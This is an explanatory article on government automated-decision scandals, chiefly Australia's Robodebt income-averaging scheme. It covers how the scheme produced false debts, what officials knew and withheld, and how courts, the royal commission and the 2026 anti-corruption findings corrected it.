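# Government algorithm scandals and how they were corrected

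## Automated decisions in government and the ways they get corrected

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely determines, without an official examining the individual case. Governments use them to calculate benefits, choose whom to investigate for fraud and bill people for money they appear to owe. Between 2013 and 2020, several governments ran systems that wrongly accused, billed or downgraded large numbers of people, and later had to reverse course. Some did so much faster than others. England withdrew its computed exam grades four days after publishing them in August 2020, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme, which billed benefit recipients for debts many of them did not owe, ran for more than four years.

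Government software often contributes to a decision without making it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, counts systems that recommend a decision to an official, summarise a file or gather the facts as automated decision-making. An official's signature changes little if the official only passes on the output. The Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025) requires any provision that authorises automated decisions to identify, by position or title, the person ultimately responsible. The law then treats the output as that person's decision, even if they never saw the case.

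### Data matching, fixed rules and learned models

Many automated decisions begin with data matching. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Guidelines on data matching in Australian Government administration* (2014) define this as bringing together at least two sets of personal data from different sources and comparing them to produce a match, which can be a "meaningful discrepancy". A benefits agency might get employers' pay reports from the tax office, pair them with its own records, and list everyone whose figures differ. A difference can mean that someone hid income, but it can also mean that the program paired two different people's records, that one file covers a year and the other a fortnight, or that an employer reported the wrong figure. The guidelines therefore suggest checking a match against the source data, with third parties or with the person concerned.

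The kind of program determines what happens to the matched data. Some programs apply a fixed rule, which is a calculation that people write out in advance and anyone with the inputs can check by hand. For example, under the rule "pay 400 a month, less half of any earnings above 200", a person who earned 300 gets 350.

A learned model is a statistical program whose weights a computer fits to past data. The Dutch city of Rotterdam, for example, built one to estimate who else might be cheating, using records of people it had already investigated, each labelled as fraud or no fraud. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the model as 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a person, whose results are added into a single number. Once trained, such a model gives the same output for the same input, as a benefit formula does. But nobody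 chose its weights, and nobody can follow its calculation on paper the way a claimant can follow a benefit formula.

Agencies often use both data matching and machine-learning models. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) found that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) matches claims against other bodies' records and has also built at least five machine-learning models, four of which were pilots at the time of the disclosures. Flagged claims go to at least one caseworker.

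### Risk scores and false positives

Rotterdam's number was a risk score, which ranks people by estimated likelihood of fraud or error and which an agency uses to choose whom to investigate. A risk score can also come from a fixed rule. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the formula that DUO, the Dutch student grants agency, used to look for misuse. The formula multiplied a factor for the student's type of education by the sum of two other factors, and students who scored 80 or more were placed in the highest risk category.

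A person whom a system wrongly flags, accuses or bills is a false positive. Even a fairly good flag produces many of them when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 claimants commit fraud, and that a flag catches 80% of those who do and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit fraud | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
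| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 people flagged, 160 (14%) are guilty. In general, the proportion of flagged people who are guilty is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of people who commit fraud (the base rate), *s* is the share of them that the system flags, and *f* is the share of honest people it wrongly flags. For even half of the people it flags to be guilty, this system would have to wrongly flag only about 1.6% of honest claimants instead of 10%.

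The agency could still call the system 90% accurate, because it classifies 8,980 of the 10,000 people correctly. It could add that investigators who picked claimants at random would find fraud in 2% of cases, so the flag makes their work seven times as productive. Both statements are fair, and the second is a good argument for risk scores. The harm to the 980 people wrongly flagged depends on what happens next. If a caseworker reviews the file and closes it, the harm may be a few anxious weeks. If the flag itself stops a payment or creates a debt, the agency has penalised about six honest people for every guilty one.

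In Britain, two-thirds of the housing benefit claims that an automated system marked as high risk over three years were legitimate, according to official figures reported in the Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). DWP had justified the rollout with a pilot in which two-thirds of high-risk cases had the wrong payment, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the figures. The imaginary flag above, right 14% of the time when 2% of people cheat, would be right 67% of the time if 20% did. One possible explanation for the gap is therefore that the pilot tested an unusually error-prone group, which would make the system look more accurate than it would be nationally. The published rates alone do not settle whether that happened.

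### Who has to prove what

Ordinarily, whoever claims a debt must prove it. When the burden of proof is reversed, the accused person must disprove the claim instead. An agency can ask someone to explain a discrepancy without reversing the burden. OAIC recommends doing so by telling the person about the match, the conclusion drawn and the action proposed, then allowing a reasonable time to respond, such as 14 days. The burden is reversed if the person doesn't answer, or answers incompletely, and the agency bills them instead of finding evidence of the debt.

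Robodebt worked in the second way. Recipients often had to find payslips and bank statements going back several years, although the department could legally demand those documents itself, as Community Legal Centres Australia points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

The arrangement is hardest on people with few records and little money. A salaried employee with one employer and an online bank account can settle the matter in an evening, but someone who worked casual shifts for several employers, moved house often or lost touch with a business that has since closed may have nothing to send. The law blog barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces evidence to an Australian Senate committee from a worker who never knew in advance what the next shifts would pay. Officials told the worker to guess, then later raised a large debt, and handing over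 some payslips made no difference. People who cannot pay a lawyer, or cannot manage without next week's payment, also have reason to accept a repayment plan for a debt that does not exist.

Reversing the burden of proof also hides false positives from the agency, because its records don't distinguish honest people who fail to prove their innocence from guilty people who were correctly flagged. If a third of the 980 honest people in the example cannot prove their innocence, about 327 end up with bills, twice the number of guilty people flagged.

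### One person's decision and the system behind it

Most legal remedies correct a single decision. When a claimant asks for a review of a debt, an official or tribunal checks the payslips and reduces or cancels the debt. The same calculation still applies to everyone else, including people who paid without complaint. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that one error in design or operation can produce a very large number of invalid decisions, and advises agencies to plan before launch how they would suspend a system, remake its decisions or waive debts on a large scale.

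An agency can lose many individual cases without learning from them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that Australia publish first-instance tribunal rulings on social security that involve significant points of law, and that the agency have a system for bringing such cases to senior officials. Unpublished rulings are of little use to later claimants. An agency may also keep a court from ruling on its method by quickly cancelling the debt of anyone who sues. Correcting the system takes a ruling, law or political decision about the method itself. In Australia, a consent order in one woman's case, *Amato*, served this purpose and also supported a successful class action.

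Correction of a system has five stages, each with its own date:

1. The system stops: the agency ceases to apply the faulty method to new cases. A pause followed by a restart does not count.
2. The government admits the error. A minister, an agency head or a court order that the government accepts puts on record that the method was wrong or unlawful. Regret about "distress" or "poor communication" falls short of this.
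3. The people harmed receive redress, meaning refunds, cancelled debts and compensation. Where the harm was a lower grade or fewer hours of care, the equivalent is restoring them.
4. Someone answers for it, through resignation, discipline, an official finding of misconduct or prosecution.
5. The law or practice changes, so that the agency could not simply do the same again.

The order of the stages varies, and the gaps between them can be long. Redress may begin before anyone admits fault, and a minister may resign when refunds have barely started. In Australia the fourth stage continued into 2026, when the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found serious corrupt conduct by two officials over events of 2015 and 2017. Even the first stage can be hard to date. Services Australia, the agency that now runs the payments, says Robodebt operated until late 2019, while the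 Prime Minister of Australia, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, says it ended in 2020.

### Who can force a correction

Faulty automated systems get stopped through five channels: courts and tribunals, legislators, watchdogs, journalists, and the people harmed. These differ in whether they can force an agency to hand over information and whether they can force it to change what it does.

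A court can order documents, set aside a debt and declare a whole method unlawful. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, recounts how the District Court of The Hague declared SyRI, a Dutch system for finding welfare fraud, unlawful in 2020 because it violated the right to private life. Tribunals can usually replace only the decision in front of them. Neither courts nor tribunals can open a case on their own initiative, so a method that nobody challenges never reaches a judge.

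Legislators can summon ministers and officials, publish what they learn, rewrite the law and, in parliamentary systems, remove a government. They do not decide individual claims, and a governing majority can protect its own ministers. They also struggle to get information from the executive. *Accountability and justice*, the final report of an inquiry into Robodebt by the Australian Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs, has a part headed "The deliberate withholding of information", and government senators dissented.

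A watchdog is an official body, such as an ombudsman, audit office, statistics regulator or data protection authority, that can investigate and report but usually cannot compel an agency to change. An ombudsman makes recommendations and depends on the agency for much of its information. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme considered that dependence serious enough to recommend that departments have a statutory duty to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman. It also proposed a body with power to audit automated decisions. Privacy regulators have somewhat more power. OAIC's data-matching guidelines are voluntary, but under the Privacy Act its Commissioner can order compensation and seek civil penalties for serious and repeated breaches.

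A royal commission is in effect a temporary watchdog that can compel evidence as a court can. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 380 notices for information or documents, obtained over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. It could refer people to bodies that might punish them, but could not punish anyone itself. It existed because a new government chose to create it.

Journalists cannot compel disclosure, so they rely on sources, luck, and freedom-of-information laws that any citizen can use. In Rotterdam, city officials disclosed the model's training data by accident, as Feathers (2023) recounts in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*. Currie and Spring examined 51 public requests about DWP's fraud detection and found that seven were answered in full and 24 in part. DWP mostly cited a law-enforcement exemption, arguing that fraudsters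 would use the details to evade detection. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the exact triggers of a flag, but a weaker one for withholding how often the flag is wrong. Journalists can still turn scattered complaints into a public question that a minister has to answer.

The people harmed are the first to know that a result is wrong, because they know what they earned or where they lived. They can appeal, complain, refuse to pay, organise and vote, but they can force an agency to act only by going to a tribunal or court, which requires time, evidence and often a free lawyer. Other ways of correcting errors also depend on them, because judges need someone to bring a case, and reporters and senators need people willing to describe what happened.

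### The cases

- **Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019:** the government spread people's annual income evenly over the year and billed them for the benefit overpayments this appeared to reveal.
- **Childcare benefits affair, Netherlands, about 2005–2019:** the tax authority reclaimed whole years of benefit from parents over small or unproven faults.
- **Exam grades, England, 2020:** after the pandemic cancelled exams, the regulator used a statistical formula that lowered many of the grades teachers had proposed.
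- **Unemployment insurance, Michigan, United States, 2013–2015:** a computer system accused claimants of fraud and imposed penalties, largely without human review.
- **Home care, Arkansas, United States, 2016–2018:** an algorithm cut the hours of care that disabled people received.
- **Welfare fraud models, Rotterdam and elsewhere in Europe, 2017–2021 in Rotterdam's case:** cities and agencies used learned models to choose which recipients to investigate, and journalists obtained some of those models and tested them.

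## How Robodebt turned annual income into false debts

Australia pays unemployment benefit, student allowances and several other benefits every fortnight. From July 2010 the law also measured claimants' income by the fortnight, so someone with irregular work could qualify for the full payment in one fortnight and for nothing in the next. Claimants reported their earnings each fortnight to Centrelink, the arm of the Department of Human Services that handled benefits. The Australian Taxation Office had less detailed records, showing the total each employer had reported paying a person over the year, or over the period they had worked there. Robodebt used those totals to check the fortnightly reports.

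### From a tax record to a bill

Justice Bernard Murphy described the process in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judgment that approved the settlement of a class action over the scheme. It had five steps:

1. The department obtained from the tax office the income that a person's employers had reported.
2. Software divided that income evenly among the fortnights it covered. For a full year it divided by 26, so A$26,000 became A$1,000 a fortnight.
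3. The software compared this average with what the person had told Centrelink they earned in each fortnight.
4. Where the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system automatically sent a letter saying that the tax office had different information. The letter asked the person to confirm or update their income by a set date, and warned that the department would otherwise rely on the tax figures.
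5. If the person did not reply, or sent too little to explain the difference, the system assumed that they had earned the average in every fortnight. It recalculated their benefits on that basis and sent a notice of debt.

The notice mentioned the right to a review. If the person neither paid nor won a review, the government could take the money from their tax refund or bank account, sue them, and add a penalty.

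If an employer had given the dates of a job, the software spread the pay over those dates instead of dividing it by 26. This worked for someone who had earned a steady wage between accurately recorded dates, but not for a casual worker who stayed on an employer's books all year and worked only some of it, or for anyone whose employer had entered the whole financial year.

The program began as a pilot in early 2015 and went through at least four versions, which Services Australia lists under names such as Online Compliance Intervention and Check and Update Past Income. The department kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019. *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges* (King, 2023) reports that the automated process examined payments made to almost 900,000 people in 2010–13. It also reports that the royal commission doubted whether the tax office and the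 department had exchanged the data lawfully.

### The checks that officials used to make

For years before Robodebt, the department matched its records against tax data, but mismatches went to a compliance officer. The officer could read the file, speak to the claimant and, if payslips were missing, use the department's legal powers to get them from the employer. This was slow, so staff investigated only a small share of the mismatches each year, mainly those that looked most likely to be real overpayments. They sometimes averaged income too, but an official looked at the case first and could see whether an average made sense for that person.

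Under Robodebt, the system could raise a debt without an official asking whether a mismatch had an innocent explanation or contacting the employer. Claimants had to find the evidence themselves. Ministers maintained for years that the method was not new, but the royal commission found "a constant misrepresentation that the scheme involved no change" in how the government assessed income or calculated debts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese read out that passage when the government released the commission's report, according to the transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

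The department had a reasonable case for checking more of the mismatches, because some claimants had under-reported their income and officers working by hand could never have reached most of them. The class action included about 202,000 people whose final debts rested largely on payslips, bank statements and other records, and Murphy thought their claims would probably fail at trial. Data matching could therefore help find real overpayments. The department acted unlawfully when it billed people based on their average income without finding out what they had earned.

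### A worked example

A hypothetical single adult without children claims Newstart Allowance, which was then the main unemployment payment, in 2010–11, the first financial year the scheme covered. She is a casual worker on one employer's books all year, but she gets no shifts for the first 13 fortnights and then earns A$2,000 in each of the next 13. She reports all of this correctly, and Centrelink pays her in the first half of the year and stops when she starts earning.

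The full payment for someone in her position was about A$470 a fortnight. Under that year's income test, the first A$62 of fortnightly earnings made no difference. Each dollar between A$62 and A$250 reduced the payment by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$250 reduced it by 60 cents. Her tax record shows A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the test gives a reduction of:

0.5 × (250 − 62) + 0.6 × (1,000 − 250) = 94 + 450 = A$544

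That is more than the whole payment, so a person who really earned A$1,000 a fortnight would have received no benefit at all.

| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Income earned and reported | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$470 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on real income | A$470 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | A$0 | A$0 |
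| Apparent overpayment | A$470 | A$0 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to about A$6,100, which is every dollar of benefit she received. She owes nothing.

Suppose her neighbour earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the same year, claimed benefit for the first 13 and told Centrelink he had no income. He does owe about A$6,100. His tax record also shows A$26,000, so the program sends them both the same bill, and no refinement of the arithmetic could tell them apart. Payslips would distinguish them, but she has none from the first half of the year because she had no work. To clear herself she would need bank statements or a letter from the employer, perhaps five or six years later.

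Her pattern of work was common among the people the scheme targeted. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, explained on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that averaging was unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. It was a particular problem for students because the academic year doesn't match the Australian tax year, which runs from July to June. A student who works full time over the summer and studies for the rest of the year earns most of their income in a few fortnights. Murphy wrote that it "should have been obvious" to senior officials and the responsible ministers that many recipients had no constant income.

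### Why an average could not prove a debt

Under Australian law, a person owes a benefit debt if they received a payment they were not entitled to. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, so the department needed evidence of a person's income in the fortnights when it claimed to have overpaid them. An annual total shows how much they earned in the year but almost nothing about when they earned it.

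The Federal Court of Australia declared a debt decision invalid where four conditions all held:

- the person's rate of payment depended on fortnightly income;
- the government assumed that the person had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported;
- it relied solely on tax office data for that assumption, with no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount;
- it reached the assumption by averaging the tax data over a longer period.

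The declaration does not rule out all averaging. If a contract shows that someone earned the same salary every fortnight, dividing the annual figure gives their correct fortnightly pay. The department had no such evidence in the cases the declaration covers, and a claimant's failure to respond was not evidence of steady pay.

The government had consented to similar declarations in the earlier *Amato* case and conceded the main point in its defence to the class action, so no judge had to decide between competing arguments about averaging. The concession is still persuasive because the government stood to lose more than A$1.7 billion in debts by making it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later also found that averaging, as the scheme used it, produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act.

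An invalid debt is one the government had not properly established. Some of the people who received one had probably been overpaid by some amount, and the government argued that this was true of several of the people who brought the class action. Because the case settled, the court never had to determine how many claimants owed money and how many, like the woman in the example, owed nothing.

### How many people, and how much money

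Published counts of Robodebt's victims differ by well over 100,000, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 648,000 | Everyone in the class action, including about 202,000 whose final debts did not rest on averaging | Federal Court of Australia |
| 526,000, or "more than 500,000" | People against whom the government said in 2023 that the scheme had unlawfully raised debts | Shorten; Prime Minister of Australia |
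| 470,000 | Debts based wholly or partly on averaging, as identified by May 2020 | Austaxpolicy |
| About 433,000 | People with a debt based wholly or partly on averaging | Federal Court of Australia |
| About 381,000 | Those among the 433,000 who had paid some or all of the debt | Federal Court of Australia |

The number of debts (470,000) is larger than the number of people (433,000) because one person could have several debts. When the government announced refunds in May 2020, it expected to pay 373,000 people, according to The New Daily (2020). That figure appears to be an earlier count of the group that the court later put at 381,000.

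The 526,000 figure is harder to explain. Albanese gave it with a total of A$1.76 billion, the same sum the court had given for 433,000 people, so the higher count doesn't reflect more money. At the same press conference Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, mentioned the 433,000 identified in court "and tens of thousands of others", but neither man said who the others were. The court's figures are better for debts based on averaging because they come from evidence in the case and are consistent, with about 52,000 people who had paid nothing and 381,000 who had paid something adding up to the total.

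The 433,000 people received bills for at least A$1.763 billion, an average of about A$4,100 each. The government collected about A$751 million of this. It also passed nearly 300,000 debts, worth A$955 million, to three private collection companies, which recovered A$97 million and earned A$11.6 million, according to The New Daily (2023). The government must therefore have collected most of the A$751 million in other ways.

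The scheme covered income from as far back as 2010–11. In 2016 Parliament abolished the six-year limit on court proceedings to recover benefit debts, which had been one protection against such old claims. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended restoring the limit because it saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors.

### Promised savings and actual costs

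The government introduced Robodebt to save money. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* describes it as part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years, while Eureka Street, an Australian magazine, puts the expected gain at A$1.7 billion.

The royal commission estimated that the government spent A$971 million setting up, running, suspending and winding back the scheme and saved A$406 million, for a net cost of A$565 million. That is more than A$2 billion worse than even the lower forecast, although the forecast covered the whole package and the commission's estimate covers only Robodebt. The commission did not try to estimate the cost of the wider damage to the economy and society.

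Some higher published totals count the same money twice. Money magazine lists A$971 million in agency costs, A$1.2 billion in "debt settlement" and A$112 million in compensation. The A$1.2 billion closely resembles a figure from Gordon Legal, the law firm that ran the class action, and that figure already included the A$112 million, along with refunds and cancelled debts. Refunds and cancellations are not really losses, since the government had no right to the money.

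The forecast was wrong for much the same reason as the debts. Shorten said that the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, had attacked the idea that unreviewed mismatches between tax and benefit records "represented mountains of gold". A mismatch is worth money to the government only if it reflects an overpayment. A budget forecast based on the assumption that most mismatches are overpayments would include the false A$6,100 debt in the example as a saving.

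### The harm to claimants

Many of the people billed already had little money. The class action settlement drew 680 objections, many from people who described financial hardship, anxiety and shame at being treated as welfare cheats. Murphy found some of the letters heart-wrenching. The objectors were a small, self-selected group, about 0.1% of the class, so their letters are better evidence of the kinds of harm that occurred than of how common each kind was.

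The department could flag people who might struggle to deal with it, but a flag could expire automatically, without anyone checking whether the person's situation had changed. These flags mattered under Robodebt because a person too ill or distressed to answer a letter would get a debt by default. The royal commission recommended that Services Australia end automatic expiry and speak to people before removing a flag. It also wanted the agency to record the difficulties of people whose payments carried no obligations such as looking for work.

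The commission wrote that "people were traumatised on the off chance they might owe money". It described the scheme's effects as extensive, devastating and continuing, and its report also covered the strain on staff who had to administer it.

Two mothers, Jennifer Miller and Kath Madgwick, gave evidence to the commission about their sons, who had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt debts. The commission learned of another death that appeared to have resulted from a letter sent under the scheme in 2017. It concluded that the scheme was responsible for harm to the families of people who took their own lives because of the despair it caused.

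## What Australian officials knew and withheld, 2014 to 2019

Officials wrote down the main legal objection to Robodebt months before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits law and policy, while the Department of Human Services paid people and checked their claims. Human Services devised the scheme in 2014, and within weeks of discussing it, Social Services staff concluded that it conflicted with the law. The Cabinet then approved it based on papers that left out the objection. Two years later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman had to ask twice before receiving the 2014 legal advice, which came with a false explanation.

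### The warnings of 2014

The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which examined the conduct of six people involved in the scheme, traced the proposal through departmental emails. Human Services knew early on that averaging could produce wrong debts. In July 2014 John Barnett, one of its lawyers, raised concerns about the accuracy of the amounts and suggested telling people only that they might have a debt, without quoting a figure. Jason Ryman, who was developing the proposal, wrote to a colleague in August that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". Staff concluded that internal reviews and appeals would deal with the errors. By December they had calculated that averaging made debts 13% larger, which should have worried them because the choice of method cannot change what a person owes.

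Social Services was more critical. On 7 November David Mason, an acting director who dealt with benefit rates and means testing, told colleagues that the method "does not accord with legislation", because the law assessed earnings by the fortnight. He could not see how the government would defend a debt calculated this way in a tribunal or court, especially since Human Services had the power to get earnings details from employers. He warned that Social Services could not let an averaged debt "reach a tribunal" and that officials would have to investigate fully whenever someone asked for a review.

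The department's lawyers were more guarded than the policy official who said plainly that averaging broke the law. On 18 December Simon Jordan advised that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Officials later found this formal legal advice easier to explain away than the policy official's statement.

Murray Kimber, a Social Services manager, had told colleagues in November that they would rule out the idea and tell Human Services once the legal advice arrived. Nobody did so before the Christmas break. Two officials who had met Human Services staff in October told investigators in 2025 that they had thought the proposal laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear, but neither had said so at the time.

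### How averaging vanished from the Cabinet papers

Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, took over as social services minister on 23 December 2014 and asked Human Services for ways to protect the welfare budget from fraud and error. Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager responsible for business integrity, drafted a reply that included the averaging plan. He acknowledged in it that the plan would require "changes to the treatment of income away from fortnightly attribution".

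In January 2015, Ryman asked Human Services' own lawyers whether the department could require people to respond online, and whether it could apply the result automatically if they did not. He did not ask whether averaging was lawful, and the lawyers answered only the questions he asked.

On 12 February Human Services sent ministers the plan in an executive minute, a briefing on which a minister records a decision. The minute included Social Services' advice that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison signed the minute on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments would develop the plan and work on the legal changes.

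The version for Cabinet, ready by 3 March, did not mention averaging or legal risk. It said no legislation was necessary and gave an assurance that the plan would not change how the government assessed income. The royal commission later called that assurance false, in an overview chapter that the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Withnell had told Kimber and another Social Services manager, Paul McBride, on 27 February that the revised plan would not involve averaging. He then deleted the references to averaging from the Cabinet proposal and added the assurance about income. The Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the plan on 25 March.

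Under the proposal, Human Services still intended to carry out 866,857 reviews, and expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Compliance officers had been checking about 20,000 files a year, so the reviews would have taken them 43 years. Software could work much faster only by calculating debts from tax records without payslips, which meant averaging. The royal commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed averaging had been removed.

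The 2026 investigation found that Kimber and McBride did know by 25 March that the plan used averaging, but had come to accept Human Services' argument that this was no different in principle from what compliance officers had always done as a last resort. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, seems to have believed for some time that the plan no longer used averaging. The argument her colleagues accepted was weak, because compliance officers had looked for other evidence before averaging.

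### What the Ombudsman saw in 2017

By January 2017 newspapers were running many stories about people with plainly wrong debts, and the Ombudsman's office opened an investigation on its own initiative. Social Services officials met its staff on 16 January. The royal commission found that Wilson did not mention the 2014 legal advice.

Social Services then obtained a new opinion from one of its in-house lawyers. The lawyer advised that officials could use averaged income "as a last resort" if a person had been given the chance to provide details and had not, but cited no legislation or court ruling to support this. The royal commission found that the opinion was wrong and that the lawyer had been under pressure.

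On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice on averaging. Social Services sent the new opinion without the 2014 advice, which Wilson intentionally left out, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026). When the office pressed for earlier advice, officials supplied it in a document that also contained the 2017 opinion. They said that Human Services had since changed the plan to let people correct the tax figures, and that this had settled the legal concern.

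That explanation was untrue, because Human Services' draft of December 2014 already gave people an opportunity to correct the figures. Adding that opportunity would not have solved the legal problem anyway, since a claimant's silence was not evidence of steady pay. Officials also withheld the instructions for the 2014 advice. Those instructions would have shown the Ombudsman that the lawyer had considered essentially the same scheme. The head of Social Services then wrote to the Ombudsman that the system operated "in line with legislative requirements".

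Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, told the royal commission that he had remained doubtful about the scheme's lawfulness and should have referred the matter to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). A draft of his report questioned the scheme's legality, but the final version did not.

In his April 2017 report, which Human Services staff had helped to shape, the Ombudsman was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available and that its rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". The first finding was true only in the sense that the software calculated correctly from the figures it had. Averaging was also not a last resort in practice. By 27 January 2017, according to its own figures, Human Services had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of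 those who had gone through the online system.

For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful, using it to rebut criticism from journalists, opposition politicians, welfare groups, academics and a Senate committee. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports the royal commission's conclusion that the investigation "did more harm than good" because it gave the scheme's supporters "a shield against criticism". The deception explains much of this failure, but Glenn could have published his doubts even without the missing documents.

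The Ombudsman's office raised the legal question again in 2018. Human Services replied that averages were the best evidence available when people did not provide their own, and persuaded the office to leave legality out of a 2019 follow-up report. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that lawyers in each department oversee the department's answers to such investigations, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with the agency under investigation. Officials told the anti-corruption investigators in February 2026 that the government had carried out both recommendations.

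### Tribunal rulings that claimants could not read

People could challenge a debt in the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, ruled that raising debts by averaging was unlawful, and he ruled the same way in four more cases that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the royal commission counted 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied with debts calculated by averaging, and 114 in which it accepted averaging.

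Tribunal members disagreed about averaging, but the royal commission found that those who accepted it, unlike Carney, had not considered the relevant provisions and legal principles. The way to settle the conflicting rulings was to appeal, and Human Services was supposed to refer rulings that raised significant legal errors or policy issues to Social Services, which could then consider doing so. Instead, Human Services did whatever the tribunal ordered in each case, usually by finding other evidence and recalculating the debt, and went on averaging other people's income.

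The 431 rulings had little effect on anyone else's debt. The law required the head of Social Services to have "due regard" to relevant tribunal decisions, but first-tier rulings did not set binding precedents. First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, so later claimants could not cite them. An appeal to the second tier would have produced a public ruling, but claimants who had won had no reason to appeal, so the choice was left to the government.

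Even within Human Services, the rulings did not always reach the people who needed them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the royal commission that she had never read a key 2017 tribunal ruling against Robodebt, The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports. People who asked the department to reconsider a debt therefore relied on a process whose head did not know the tribunal's reasoning.

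Carney's appointment ended in September 2017, after almost 40 years. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found too little evidence to infer that the government had removed him to prevent scrutiny. In 2018 Carney published a journal article setting out the legal case against averaging.

### The consultants' report and the solicitors' draft

Human Services hired the consulting firm PwC in early 2017 to help fix the scheme's operational problems. The contract included a final report, which PwC largely completed but never delivered. The report was critical of the scheme. The department paid the rest of the fee anyway.

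The royal commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, had told a PwC employee not to provide the report because she wanted to hide from the Ombudsman that the scheme was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it more likely that Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary, had made the decision without her. Golightly supervised the work day to day, was responsible for the contract and had tried more than once to influence the results. Campbell denied involvement on oath. None of the eight documents PwC gave investigators recorded an instruction to stop, so the finding depends on inference. Both women worried about leaks and freedom-of-information requests, which is a possible motive for not accepting a critical report.

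In mid-2018 Human Services finally referred a tribunal ruling against averaging to Social Services. The tribunal member had relied on Carney's article. Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice, and in August received draft advice that the government could not determine a person's entitlement by averaging income reported by employers. Officials did not obtain a final version or act on the draft.

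Holmes wrote that the officials should at least have gone straight to the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, after receiving the draft legal advice. They did not get the Solicitor-General's opinion until September 2019, after two claimants had taken the government to court, and it reached much the same conclusion as the draft. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November, 15 months after the draft arrived. The royal commission recommended that both departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had decided not to.

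### The anti-corruption findings of 2026

In July 2023 the royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report. The anti-corruption body decided in 2024 to take no action. After complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision, and Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour began an investigation in April 2025. The results came out on 11 March 2026:

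| Person | What the royal commission had found | Finding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, Human Services | Knew that the Cabinet proposal concealed averaging and did nothing to correct it | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Serena Wilson, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, Human Services' chief lawyer | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
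| Kathryn Campbell, Human Services | Helped mislead Cabinet, halted a request for legal advice and stopped the PwC report | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, minister | Allowed Cabinet to be misled | No corrupt conduct |

Kilgour suspected that Withnell may have believed the scheme needed no new legislation. But she found his conduct corrupt because he told Social Services the plan would not involve averaging when he knew it would.

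She did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities used for a finding of corrupt conduct. Some of the best evidence was also unusable, because answers that witnesses are compelled to give to such inquiries generally cannot be used in their own criminal trials. Withnell told investigators that he had always known the proposal involved averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that without that admission, there would be reasonable doubt about his involvement and state of mind.

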